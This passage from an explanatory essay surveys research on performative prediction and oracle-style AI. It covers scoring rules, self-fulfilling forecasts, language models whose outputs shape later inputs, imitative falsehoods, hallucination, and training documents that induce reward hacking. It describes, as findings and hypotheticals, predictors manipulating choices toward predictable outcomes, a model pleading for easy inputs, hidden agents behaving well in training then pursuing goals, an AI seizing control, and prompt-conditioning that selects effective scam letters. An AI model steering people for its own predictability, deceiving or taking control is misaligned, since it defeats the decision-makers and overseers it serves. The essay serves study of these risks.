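- Believing the more hopeful predictor can be hard to accept when the two disagree. With two predictors, averaging their answers also works for most reasonable decision-makers, but with three or more this needs further conditions.
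- The options must be detailed enough. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the predictor free to influence what they order there. Long lists of options are less of a problem, because Hudson shows how to search them with few comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the options with the best predicted results. Hudson deliberately used a training method that let the predictive model learn from how its predictions affected that choice.

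Without competition, the model became more accurate about the options the decision-maker chose but less accurate across all the options. It had learned to steer the decision-maker towards options with predictable outcomes, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two slightly different versions of its predictions removed the behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the predictions' effect on the choice. Competition between identical predictions did no better than that training. Hudson built the incentive to manipulate into the training, so the experiments show that competition can counteract the incentive, but not how often ordinary training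 would create it.

### Paying for results, or only for error

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij examined when questions about each option have correct answers in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (October 2025). If nothing else is known about how people react, a correct answer is guaranteed only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through what the question specifies. For example, a forecast of Covid-19 cases might affect the number of cases only by leading a government to impose social distancing. There may then be no correct forecast of the number of cases, but there is a correct forecast of cases under each policy.

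A predictor may have no reason to give a correct answer even when one exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a highway where traffic jams are hard to predict. A forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, send everyone to a more predictable road, and score well on its forecast for that road. They prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems for every way people might react, and they propose two alternatives.

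One is to reward the predictor for good outcomes, with a small bonus for accuracy. The hospital could award one point for each patient who survives. Extra care raises the chance of survival from 10 to 80 percent, so a predictor that steers the hospital away from it loses 0.7 points on average. If the accuracy bonus is never more than 0.6, no gain in predictability can make up for that loss. The predictor does best by securing the care and then reporting the risk accurately.

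This method requires the hospital to put a number on every outcome and to know the smallest difference between any two options. Hudson objects that decision-makers often cannot specify what they value, and that some outcomes might change their values or their ability to report them. The method also gives the predictor a preference about outcomes. Preferring that patients survive is harmless here, but it means the system is no longer a pure predictor.

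The second proposal removes the reward for predictability and keeps only the penalty for error. The hospital cannot observe the error in a single case, because a patient either lives or dies, but it can estimate it over many. Suppose the predicted risk with extra care is 30 percent, and 20 of 100 such patients die. The squared gap between 0.3 and 0.2 is 0.01. Chance alone would produce a small gap even for a perfect forecast, so the hospital subtracts 0.0016, which leaves an estimated error of 0.0084.

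A correct forecast now has an expected error of zero, whether the event is nearly certain or a coin toss, so the predictor neither gains nor loses by steering the hospital towards predictable deaths. If it falsely predicts that extra care won't help and the hospital believes it, its forecast for patients without the care is still accurate, so its measured error is still zero. The false prediction scores as well as a true one unless the hospital sometimes tries both options.

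The same thing would happen in the bank example. The forecaster would no longer gain by announcing certainty, because the true chance would then be 94.6 percent. But forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all have zero error, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer one over another. The newspaper would also need many comparable banks with the same forecast, whereas people usually want to know about one bank.

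Asking for a forecast under each possible decision is awkward for bank runs in any case, because thousands of depositors decide separately. Depositors would still read and react to a forecast such as "the chance of a run if the government guarantees deposits". The newspaper could instead treat the number it prints as the decision. Its editor would privately ask two competing predictors how likely a run would be after each possible announcement, and then print 10 percent, one of the numbers that would come true if printed. This would work only if the predictors knew how depositors would react and depositors did not see the private answers. The editor would be responsible for the effect, having chosen which of those numbers to print.

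### What wanting a high score assumes

Besides forecasting well, the predictor that announces certainty needs a model of how the true chance depends on its announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues assume from the start that it has one. It must also compare possible announcements by the score each would earn after people had reacted, and choose the highest-scoring one even when that announcement differs from its estimate of what will happen.

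Aiming for a high score is therefore different from aiming to be accurate. A system that aimed only to match its announcement to its estimate would accept 10, 60 or 90 percent, and would reject 100. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical data could produce such a system, because its predictions can't change the past. It might learn to match its announcements to its estimates without learning to use those announcements to influence events. If it later made a forecast that people would read, it could keep revising the number to account for their reaction until it reached a fixed point.

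Training a system with a scoring rule does not by itself give the system the goal of maximising that score, in the same way that a student whose teacher gives marks may or may not care about marks. Hudson lists four ways in which the goal, or behaviour that looks like it, could arise:

- The system might choose its forecasts by searching for the ones with the highest expected score.
- Selection among many systems, through training methods or commercial competition, might favour those with the highest scores.
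- A system trained only on past events might behave differently once it can influence new ones.
- Developers might adopt training methods that work differently from today's.

How likely any of these is depends on how the system was trained, which the next section takes up for text predictors.

A system that does maximise its score has both the model of people and the goal that the deception argument requires. It prefers predictable outcomes to unpredictable ones, so it is not a pure predictor, but developers could easily mistake it for one. When a forecast cannot affect the event, a system scored by a strictly proper rule maximises its expected score by announcing its true estimate. Given the same information about past bank failures, it would announce the same probabilities as a system that aimed only at accuracy, and developers could not distinguish the two by testing them on those cases.

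## A text predictor whose outputs become its inputs

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The model's predictions don't change this text, so even after a wrong prediction, the next token is still the one in the document.

Once people use the model, its outputs affect its later inputs. To write an answer, it produces a token, adds it to its input and predicts the next one. People act on the answer, and later training data may include text that exists only because of it. In 2019, alignment researchers discussed whether this feedback could lead a model that had learned only to predict to start choosing predictions for their effect on what it would have to predict next.

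### Solar cells and a plea for zeros

In one scenario, engineers ask an advanced text predictor to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ...". They then train it on journal articles about the material it names, so that it can answer more detailed questions. Suppose the candidates are pyrite, whose articles tend to be confusing, and hematite, whose articles tend to be clear. If the system has learned that its answer affects which articles it is trained on, it might name hematite because those articles would be easier to predict.

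In another scenario, nobody plans the feedback. The system has to complete a sentence about a law that the EU passed today. It predicts that if it outputs a plea for help, claiming that it is trapped in a computer chip and will suffer unless someone feeds it zeros, a person watching its outputs will supply the zeros. The plea is a very unlikely continuation of the sentence, but a long string of zeros is very easy to predict. The system might therefore rate the plea and the zeros together as more probable than any ordinary news report.

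The proposed cause in both scenarios is a reasoning error, and neither assumes that the system wants easy inputs. To predict a word well, a system has to consider where the text is going, so an advanced one might compare several ways the whole passage could go and choose the most plausible. Suppose it assigns a high probability to an output X and a low probability to a later text Y, and then learns that X would lead to Y. It should raise its probability for Y, but it might lower its probability for X instead.

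That inference is sometimes correct. A doctor who learns that a suspected disease always causes a rash should doubt the diagnosis if the patient has no rash. But the solar-cell articles arrive because of the answer, so how confusing they are doesn't indicate which material is promising. The same error works in the other direction in the EU scenario, where the high probability of the zeros raises the probability of the plea.

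Searching for the single most probable passage has the same effect. Suppose the system's evidence gives "pyrite" a 60 percent chance of being the right completion and "hematite" 40 percent. A thousand articles could follow "pyrite" and only ten could follow "hematite", with the articles in each group equally likely. Each combination of material and article then has a probability of 0.06 percent for "pyrite" and 4 percent for "hematite". A system that looks for the most probable combination will answer "hematite", but if it adds up the combinations for each material, it gets 60 and 40 percent again.

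Sampling avoids this mistake. A system that samples gives each answer in proportion to its probability, so it outputs "pyrite" 60 percent of the time, however confusing the articles are. It would also hardly ever produce the plea, because the many ordinary continuations together have nearly all the probability.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a standard for such a system. A model meets it if no test below a certain size can tell, noticeably better than chance, whether the last part of a passage comes from a real document or from the model. A simple test can recognise a plea for zeros, so a model that met this standard would produce such pleas about as rarely as real documents contain them.

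If the system answers "hematite" because it searched for the most probable passage, its output differs from its own estimate. Readers get a false impression of which material the evidence favours, and the system has selected the answer partly for its effect on which articles people will give it. If the system makes the reasoning error instead, its estimate for pyrite falls too, so comparing the output with the estimate would not reveal a problem.

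### What gradient descent rewards

Critics of these scenarios replied that ordinary training would discourage such outputs. Developers train language models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) in the direction that most reduces its error on the text it is currently predicting.

Suppose a model is predicting what kind of law the EU will pass. It gives "potato" a probability of 50 percent, "corn" 20 percent and all other words 30 percent, and the document says "corn". The model calculates these probabilities from a raw score for each word. Under the logarithmic rule, the update raises the observed word's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. The push is therefore 0.8 upwards for "corn", 0.5 downwards for "potato" and 0.3 downwards for the other words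 combined. If the model had given the plea some probability, the update would have reduced that probability too, even if the plea would have led to a thousand easily predicted zeros.

The same reasoning applies to a whole document, because the model's total error is the sum of its errors on the individual tokens:

−log P(document) = −log P(token 1) − log P(token 2, given token 1) − ...

When the document is fixed, each term of the loss is lowest on average if the model outputs the true probability of the next token. A model with enough capacity can minimise every term at once, so doing worse on one token would not help it do better on later ones.

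A model can look ahead without making such a trade. In an informal test, someone asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to complete a sentence about a fierce orange predator from India in a zoo. It gave "a" a higher probability than "an", as "tiger" requires. When the sentence described a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it gave "a" and "an" almost equal probability, and wrote "orangutan" after either. The model seems to have identified the animal before choosing the article, but it did so to predict the article correctly, not to make the animal's name easier to predict.

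Later tokens do affect training, though less directly, because a language model can reuse the internal features it computes at one position when it processes later positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separated the part of each training update due to the immediate next token from the parts due to other tokens.

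In one task, a small model read a string of random tokens and then had to produce those that had most often followed the token "A". As it read, the model learned to record whether the previous token was an "A". This did not help it predict the next token, which was random, but the information was useful later. When the researchers stopped later errors from influencing earlier features, the model could not learn the task.

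Training therefore shapes a model for more than predicting the next token. Errors on later tokens affect what the model computes and stores, but not which token comes next in the document. Because a false prediction cannot change the later text, training on a fixed document never rewards a false prediction for making that text easier to predict.

### Where the reply is weaker

Gradient descent shapes a model's probabilities, but developers decide how to turn them into text. Some programs use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial continuations and extends each one. If the search extended far enough to include the articles, the program would tend to choose "hematite" even if all the model's probabilities were correct. A more advanced system might run a similar search internally, comparing a few rough stories without adding up the probabilities of all the alternatives.

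The reply also assumes that the documents are fixed. If the engineers keep training the solar-cell system on articles that its answers led them to choose, each update still treats those articles as given. Repeated retraining can then settle at a fixed point, as in the bank example. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the analysis to language models trained on a mixture of real text and their own output. An outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues tested could also reward a predictor for its influence on the data.

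In 2019, Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, published a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that people consult about the future. One of its engineers argues that an answer isn't really separate from the observation it predicts, so asking how probable an observation is given that the machine predicts it is like asking how probable an event is given that it happens. On this view, the machine should produce self-fulfilling predictions.

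The machine could arrive at such predictions without searching for them. Suppose someone often asks it what they are going to do, and usually does what it predicts. At first, the machine predicts from the person's ordinary habits. Following its predictions makes the person's behaviour more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. The predictions the person is most likely to follow are the most likely to persist.

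A response to the story describes this process mathematically, for a machine that does not account for its predictions' effect on outcomes. In each round, the machine predicts A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time and B otherwise. If it predicts B, B always happens. The machine treats the probability of A as fixed and weighs many hypotheses about its value. It learns by Bayesian updating, which gives more weight to hypotheses that made the observed outcomes likely. To make a prediction, it picks a hypothesis at random according to these weights, then draws A or B with the probabilities that hypothesis gives.

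If the machine predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5 percent of the time. The machine gives more weight to hypotheses under which B is common, so it predicts B more often, which makes B more common still. Eventually it almost always predicts B, and B almost always happens.

This could take an extremely long time. A Bayesian learner of this kind counts every round equally, so new evidence changes its estimate less and less. On average, halving the share of A would require about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds as the machine had already seen. But if predicting A made A happen only half the time, the machine would need about four times as many. The result therefore matters in practice only if predictions have a strong effect or if developers rely mainly on recent data.

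### A predictor's model of itself

Gradient descent can discourage only behaviour that occurs during training. A system could read about language models, infer that it is one, and conclude that people will act on its outputs, even if it has never observed them doing so. If that conclusion first affects a prediction after training, no update will have discouraged the effect. Training would also have rewarded the general habit that led to the conclusion, looking for any pattern that might help predict the text.

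In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John Maxwell (2019) calls a predictor "dualist" if it has no special awareness of itself. Its model of the world may include a machine that makes predictions, but it treats that machine like anything else. Similarly, a file compression program has no special advantage when it compresses its own code.

Critics of this picture reply that training favours simple models. A model that represented itself separately would store much of the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its description of the world. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and might lead the model to identify itself with the predictor it describes. But this would save space only if a detailed description of itself helped the model predict its training data.

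*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well current language models predict their own behaviour in various tests. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. When they saw a record of their own past behaviour instead, it was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a different model that saw the same records. Models were no better at using their own records than those of other models. They seem to learn about themselves from the same evidence an outsider would use, which fits Maxwell's picture. However, the study did not test whether they can recognise the effects of their outputs on later inputs.

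Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that a predictor could make self-fulfilling prophecies merely because its model of the world includes very good predictors. Suppose the owner of some digital records asks a predictor how likely the records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how carefully the owner protects them, which depends in turn on a forecast from a box on the owner's desk. The box is the predictor, although the predictor's model of the world does not identify the box as itself.

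Suppose forecasts of 30 and 80 percent would each come true, because a low forecast leads the owner to neglect the digital copies and print everything. The predictor roughly models the box as always giving the self-fulfilling answer that leads people to use the most paperclips. It therefore predicts that the box will output 30 percent, calculates that the records will then have a 30 percent chance of surviving, and gives that answer.

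The answer matches the predictor's estimate, is correct, and confirms its strange theory. The predictor does not want paperclips, but it gives the same answer as a truthful machine that wanted them. Comparing its outputs with its estimates or with the outcomes would reveal nothing wrong.

### Whether a goal could arise inside the predictor

None of these mechanisms requires the predictor to have a goal. But in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a powerful question-answering system does need goals, because it must choose what information to gather, which methods to use, and which of a vast number of possible answers to give. He suggests that people overlook this because telling someone the time does not feel like pursuing a goal.

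Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, turn this into an argument about systems that imitate people:

1. To imitate people, a system predicts what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. These decisions serve the goal of an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity, if possible, and use all available resources.
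5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and try to take control.

An argument for deception could use a weaker fourth step, that misleading people sometimes makes them easier to predict.

Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. Control over the world is most useful for long-term goals, but the attention-directing part needs an accurate prediction by the end of a short calculation. They also doubt that this part would come to model its choices as affecting the world. To choose between actions, it needs a model of what each action leads to, and they compare two such models.

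In the simpler model, Model N, a decision about attention changes only what the program computes, and therefore how accurate its prediction is. Model M adds that the same decision changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, through which it could affect people. Both models fit everything the system has experienced, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no noticeable effect on the outside world until it produces its output. A learner that prefers simple explanations should therefore adopt Model N, which would give it no reason to look for ways to influence the world.

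One objection is that a system that predicts people already needs a detailed model of Earth, including its computers, so Model M might need nothing extra. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model of Earth describes only what the computer actually does. To compare its options, the attention-directing part must also work out what would happen if it made choices it won't make. This requires an extra rule for inserting each possible choice into the right place in its model of the world, which makes Model M more complex.

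This is a good reply for a system that learns to imitate people from fixed records. It is weaker if developers train a system to be accurate over a whole conversation and let people respond to its early outputs. The effects of those outputs would then be visible during training, and a model limited to a single calculation could not account for them.

Cohen and Hutter also consider a hidden agent with an unrelated goal, which predicts accurately during training so that gradient descent doesn't change it, and pursues its goal later. They argue that such an agent would be useless to the network, because another part would have to work out what people would do and the agent would only approve the result each time. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training would tend to repurpose the agent's parameters for something useful. They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends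 partly on the network's design. For example, if the agent shares its parameters with the part that imitates people, it is harder to show that training would remove it.

### What training leaves open

Even a predictor with no hidden agent may behave unexpectedly once its outputs affect events. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider a predictor trained on historical data. The data contain no cases in which its own prediction affected the outcome, so they cannot determine how it will behave in such cases. Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its predictions when choosing them. They describe several ways in which predictors that performed equally well in training could differ:

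| What training leaves open | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Which world it predicts | The real world, where people read the prediction | An imagined world where nobody reads it |
| Which predictions it tries to make accurate | Only the current one | Later ones too, even if the current one suffers |
| When it aims for accuracy | When it makes the prediction | When the outcome is known, so it may try to make an old prediction come true |
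| Which connections it considers | Only what its prediction causes | Also what its prediction reveals about the choices of similar systems |

A predictor that takes later predictions into account might select answers to influence which questions people ask. Maximising total accuracy would favour answers that prompt a rapid stream of easy questions, while minimising total error would favour answers that stop people asking anything more. Neither tendency would have affected its answers during training if those answers could not influence later questions.

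A system that predicts an imagined world may still be unsafe. People who discuss whether Harry Potter could beat Superman know the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer to impress their friends. A predictor could similarly answer a question about an imagined world in a way that influences the real one.

Two such predictors can also influence each other. Suppose two companies each have one that forecasts semiconductor prices as though nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other's. If the two keep adjusting to each other, they can settle only on a forecast that comes true when people read it. The design was supposed to avoid this kind of self-fulfilling prediction.

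Hudson and Treutlein argue that training on historical data might favour an honest predictor over one that maximises its score, because the score-maximiser must also calculate which announcement would score best, and this extra step never improves its score during training. They also find it plausible that many training methods produce predictors that consider each prediction separately, although no one can verify this with current methods.

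As in the bank example, an honest predictor may still have several answers that would come true. Hudson and Treutlein think a predictor that ignores all the effects of its answers is unlikely to arise by default, and they do not know how to train one. The Scientist AI design, which a later section covers, is meant to solve this problem by keeping the effects of deployed predictions out of training.

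### Testing language models

It is difficult to test whether a language model makes these choices. Krueger and colleagues tested how a learner responds to rewards, but a language model that has finished training needs a prompt that describes the goal. It might then sacrifice an immediate reward only because it is imitating a person who plans ahead. Training the model on the game would make a failure more informative, but a capable model might recognise the test and behave differently.

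The results of a 2022 experiment are difficult to interpret. Researchers asked language models to choose at random between two statements, labelled A and B. In the main tests, one statement was harmless and the other was offensive or false. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to give answers that people rated highly, noticeably avoided the label of the offensive or false statement. The original GPT-3 models avoided it less.

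This seemed to show that the models were choosing a label to avoid writing the unpleasant statement afterwards. But the researchers later realised there was a simpler explanation. The prompt already contained both statements, so a model might avoid a label because that label appeared next to offensive text, without considering anything it would write later.

They also suggested a test that would separate the two explanations more clearly. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in a model's training text. An ordinary sentence follows it 9,999 times, and the other time it is followed by an odd symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". Given only the word "this", an accurate predictor should give the symbol a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A much higher probability might mean that the model was sacrificing accuracy on one token to make the following ones easier to predict. Running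 the test would require searching an enormous amount of training text, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this or directly tested for the same behaviour in another way.

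## A language model that predicts what people would say

A text predictor can mislead its readers even if its outputs never affect its later inputs, because much of what people write is false. Suppose a model has learned from web pages on which 70 percent of the writers who answer the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" repeat the myth that it causes arthritis. The other 30 percent correctly say that nothing in particular happens. An accurate model gives the myth a probability of 70 percent. A program that samples from the model's probabilities will repeat the myth 70 percent of the time, and one that always picks the most probable answer will repeat it every time.

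If 70 percent of people repeat a myth and the rest give the true answer, training would penalise a model that favoured the truth. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that assigns the myth a probability of 70 percent loses an average of 0.61 points per answer, while one that assigns the true answer 95 percent loses 2.11.

The output is a good prediction of what a web writer would say. But someone who asks the question to learn about knuckles takes the output as an answer and ends up with a false belief, even though nobody selected that answer for its effect on the reader.

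It is less clear whether the output differs from the system's own estimate. The output matches the model's estimate of what people write. But if the same question appeared in a medical textbook, the model might assign the true answer a probability of 95 percent. Both probabilities are estimates of what some writer would say, and neither has to be an estimate of what cracking does to a joint.

### Measuring imitated falsehoods

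In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made the first systematic measurement of this problem. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model's training text makes it likely. Other errors occur because a model has learned too little, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. Better learning should remove arithmetic errors but make imitative falsehoods more common.

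They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94 percent of a sample of them. The best result for a model was 58 percent, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. With an ordinary prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 did worse:

| Parameters in GPT-3 | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
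|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The test counts an answer as true if it contains no false claim, so "No comment" passes. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall as the models grew. The larger versions mostly gave false answers where the smallest had given uninformative ones.

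The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also exaggerates the trend. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. On the 380 questions they wrote afterwards without this filter, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest version to 0.258 for the second largest, then rose to 0.284 for the largest.

Other checks also suggest that the models were imitating people. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions was not the cause. The largest GPT-3 gave true answers 12.5 percent of the time after a prompt that encouraged falsehoods and 58.1 percent after the one that encouraged truth. This fits the idea that a prompt changes which kind of writer the model predicts, although much of the improvement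 came from non-committal answers.

Several models released soon afterwards did better, and in some families the largest versions were more truthful than smaller ones. Their developers had filtered the training text more heavily, trained the models on people's preferences or let them search the web. An Anthropic model became more truthful with size only after extra training to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, larger versions were still less truthful. Developers can therefore reduce imitative falsehoods, but often by training the model to do something other than predict what people write.

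### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even a model trained only on true statements will produce false ones if it is a well-calibrated predictor. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

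Their proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. In the recognition test, half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. The model counts as classifying a statement as true if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

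- err is the probability that the model produces a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies in the recognition test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

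Suppose the model only has to state one person's birthday, and its training text contains no clue to the date. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 363/364, slightly below the actual rate of 364/365.

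A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. But if the people in its training text usually give a date, this model would predict them badly, and its δ would be large. Ordinary training on text keeps δ small, because if the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability in total, rescaling that probability would improve its score.

The model in the birthday example gives each date a suitable probability, but the reader cannot see these probabilities. A weather forecaster with the same uncertainty would publish them. The language model's program instead picks one date and prints "15 June", which reads like an answer from someone who knows the birthday.

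An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), established a lower limit on such errors for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times.

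Kalai and colleagues don't think such errors are inevitable in AI systems generally. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else. Developers also train chat models further, but the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, a model with an 80 percent chance of being right loses a point on average by answering, so it scores better with "I don't know".

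### Predicting someone who lies

Training text also contains deliberate lies. Suppose a model has to continue a letter from a scammer who calls himself Mr Dunn of the bank's security team. He has told a retired teacher that thieves are about to empty her account, and in the next paragraph he has to stop her from phoning the bank. To predict that paragraph well, the model must infer what Dunn wants, what the teacher believes, and which excuse she would accept. For example, he might tell her not to call because the thieves have an accomplice at her branch.

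This is close to the calculation in the deception argument, but Dunn is the one who aims to deceive her, and the model uses his aim only as a fact about him. If the next page were a police report, the same facts about Dunn would help the model predict an accurate account of the fraud.

Many researchers therefore distinguish the predictor from the character whose words it predicts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this distinction to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person talking to a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing. Anthropic, which published the work, is confident that this explains an important part of how current assistants behave,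 but less sure how complete the explanation is.

The continuation of Dunn's letter matches the model's estimate of what Dunn would write. Whether it deceives anyone depends on how people use it. A bank could print it in a leaflet about fraud without misleading anyone, but a criminal could post it to the teacher to deceive them.

### Whether the predictor can be cleverer than the liar

Yudkowsky argues that predicting people can take more intelligence than being one of them, contrary to the common view that a system trained to imitate people cannot become more capable than they are. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model predicting what follows 8,633 has to find the factors, which becomes far harder than multiplying as the numbers grow. Similarly, scientists report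 results they observed, but the model has to predict those results before reading them.

A system can also predict mistakes that it wouldn't make itself. An excellent chess player can imitate a beginner by choosing the blunders a beginner would make. Similarly, a strong predictor of Dunn's letters might understand the teacher better than Dunn does and still reproduce his spelling mistakes and weaker excuses.

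Christiano agrees that a model could keep improving at the task past human level, but he doubts that we can infer much about what a particular model has learned from how hard the task is. In his example, a player of rock-paper-scissors sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a program that wins a third of its games need not have learned anything about codes. Others add that a system with limited computing power would waste it by trying to predict people's random errors.

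Christiano asks how a model arrives at its predictions. It might reason in its own way to predict what a person would say, or it might reach useful conclusions by predicting a person's reasoning one step at a time. He suggests comparing two ways of forecasting how a news story will turn out: predicting the outcome directly, and predicting the words of a person thinking the story through. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from following human steps. He expects each method to be better in some respects.

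How the model finds Dunn's excuse matters for detecting deception. If it writes out Dunn's reasoning, people can read the plan, which will be roughly as good as one Dunn could have made. If it works out the excuse internally, there may be no readable record of how it did so. In both cases, training discourages an excuse much cleverer than any Dunn would think of, because such an excuse is a prediction error.

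The prompt can remove this limit. If a model has learned from chess records that list the winner before the moves, a user can get stronger play from White by first stating that White won. The same method works for fraud. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 fraudulent letters are clumsy and fool 1 percent of their readers, while the other 100 are skilful and fool 20 percent. Given only the opening "Dear Madam", an accurate model produces a skilful letter 10 percent of the time. If the user writes in the prompt that the letter below cost a woman her savings, only the letters that worked are relevant. Those are 9 clumsy letters and 20 skilful ones, so the share of skilful letters rises to 69 percent.

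The model is equally accurate with both prompts and has no goal of making the letter work. But in the second prompt the user specifies a letter that worked, and so selects the output for its effect on a reader without generating and comparing alternatives.

### When the predicted writer is another AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people might use a very capable predictor in this way for useful work, such as research on AI safety. The paper compares a language model's training data to the view from a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into training text. A prompt is evidence about what the camera saw, and the model infers what kind of world would have produced that text.

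A user can give the model only text. If the user writes that a report is reliable, the model gets evidence that someone wrote those words, not the fact that the report is reliable. (The Scientist AI design, covered in a later section, marks text as somebody's claim for this reason.) When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced a reply that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research group, it produced a purported full solution. The added description made a different kind of document more likely, but it probably did not make the model any better at the problem.

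Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Under this assumption, it would seize computers to improve its forecasts only if it was predicting an agent that would. They therefore consider it highly unsafe to ask a powerful predictor what another AI, or the predictor itself, would write. If that AI would manipulate its readers, an accurate prediction of its words will also manipulate whoever reads them, even if the AI does not exist.

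A user might get such a prediction without asking for one, because strange authors become more plausible as the requested work becomes more surprising. Suppose a prompt presents a complete and correct solution to the alignment problem, dated this year. The model might estimate a chance of one in a million that people found such a solution this year, and three in a million that an unknown AI produced the document to trick them. Leaving aside other explanations such as fiction, the probability that the AI wrote the document, given that it exists, is 75 percent.

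They recommend asking the model for work by people in a world without advanced AI. Developers could also attach the true date and web address to each training document, so that later prompts could specify a trustworthy source. Asking for documents from the future would give the model more advanced human research to predict, but more of the documents might have AI authors. Asking for documents from the present reduces the risk of predicting an AI author, but an impressive result would be more surprising in a present-day document. The researchers don't settle which is better.

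### Stories about misaligned AI in the training text

Using a language model as a chatbot means asking it to predict what an AI would say. The model's training text includes science fiction about AIs that turn against people and research papers about AIs that might lie. Some researchers worry that a model will learn from these texts how an AI is expected to behave and then behave that way, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

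Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in early 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking, but it rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent in the largest model. Documents that described Claude as never reward hacking lowered the rate to 3.5 percent. One of the other models showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why.

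The documents also made a smaller model more deceptive in some tasks. Realistic further training mostly removed that increase, although in one version deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percent. The researchers also used a very large volume of documents on a single theme, unlike ordinary web text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal conditions in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant must choose between a good action and a harmful or deceptive one. For about two thirds of the questions, they also generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, which made up about 1 percent of some models' training text. The table shows the share of bad choices before any further training.

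| Training text | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
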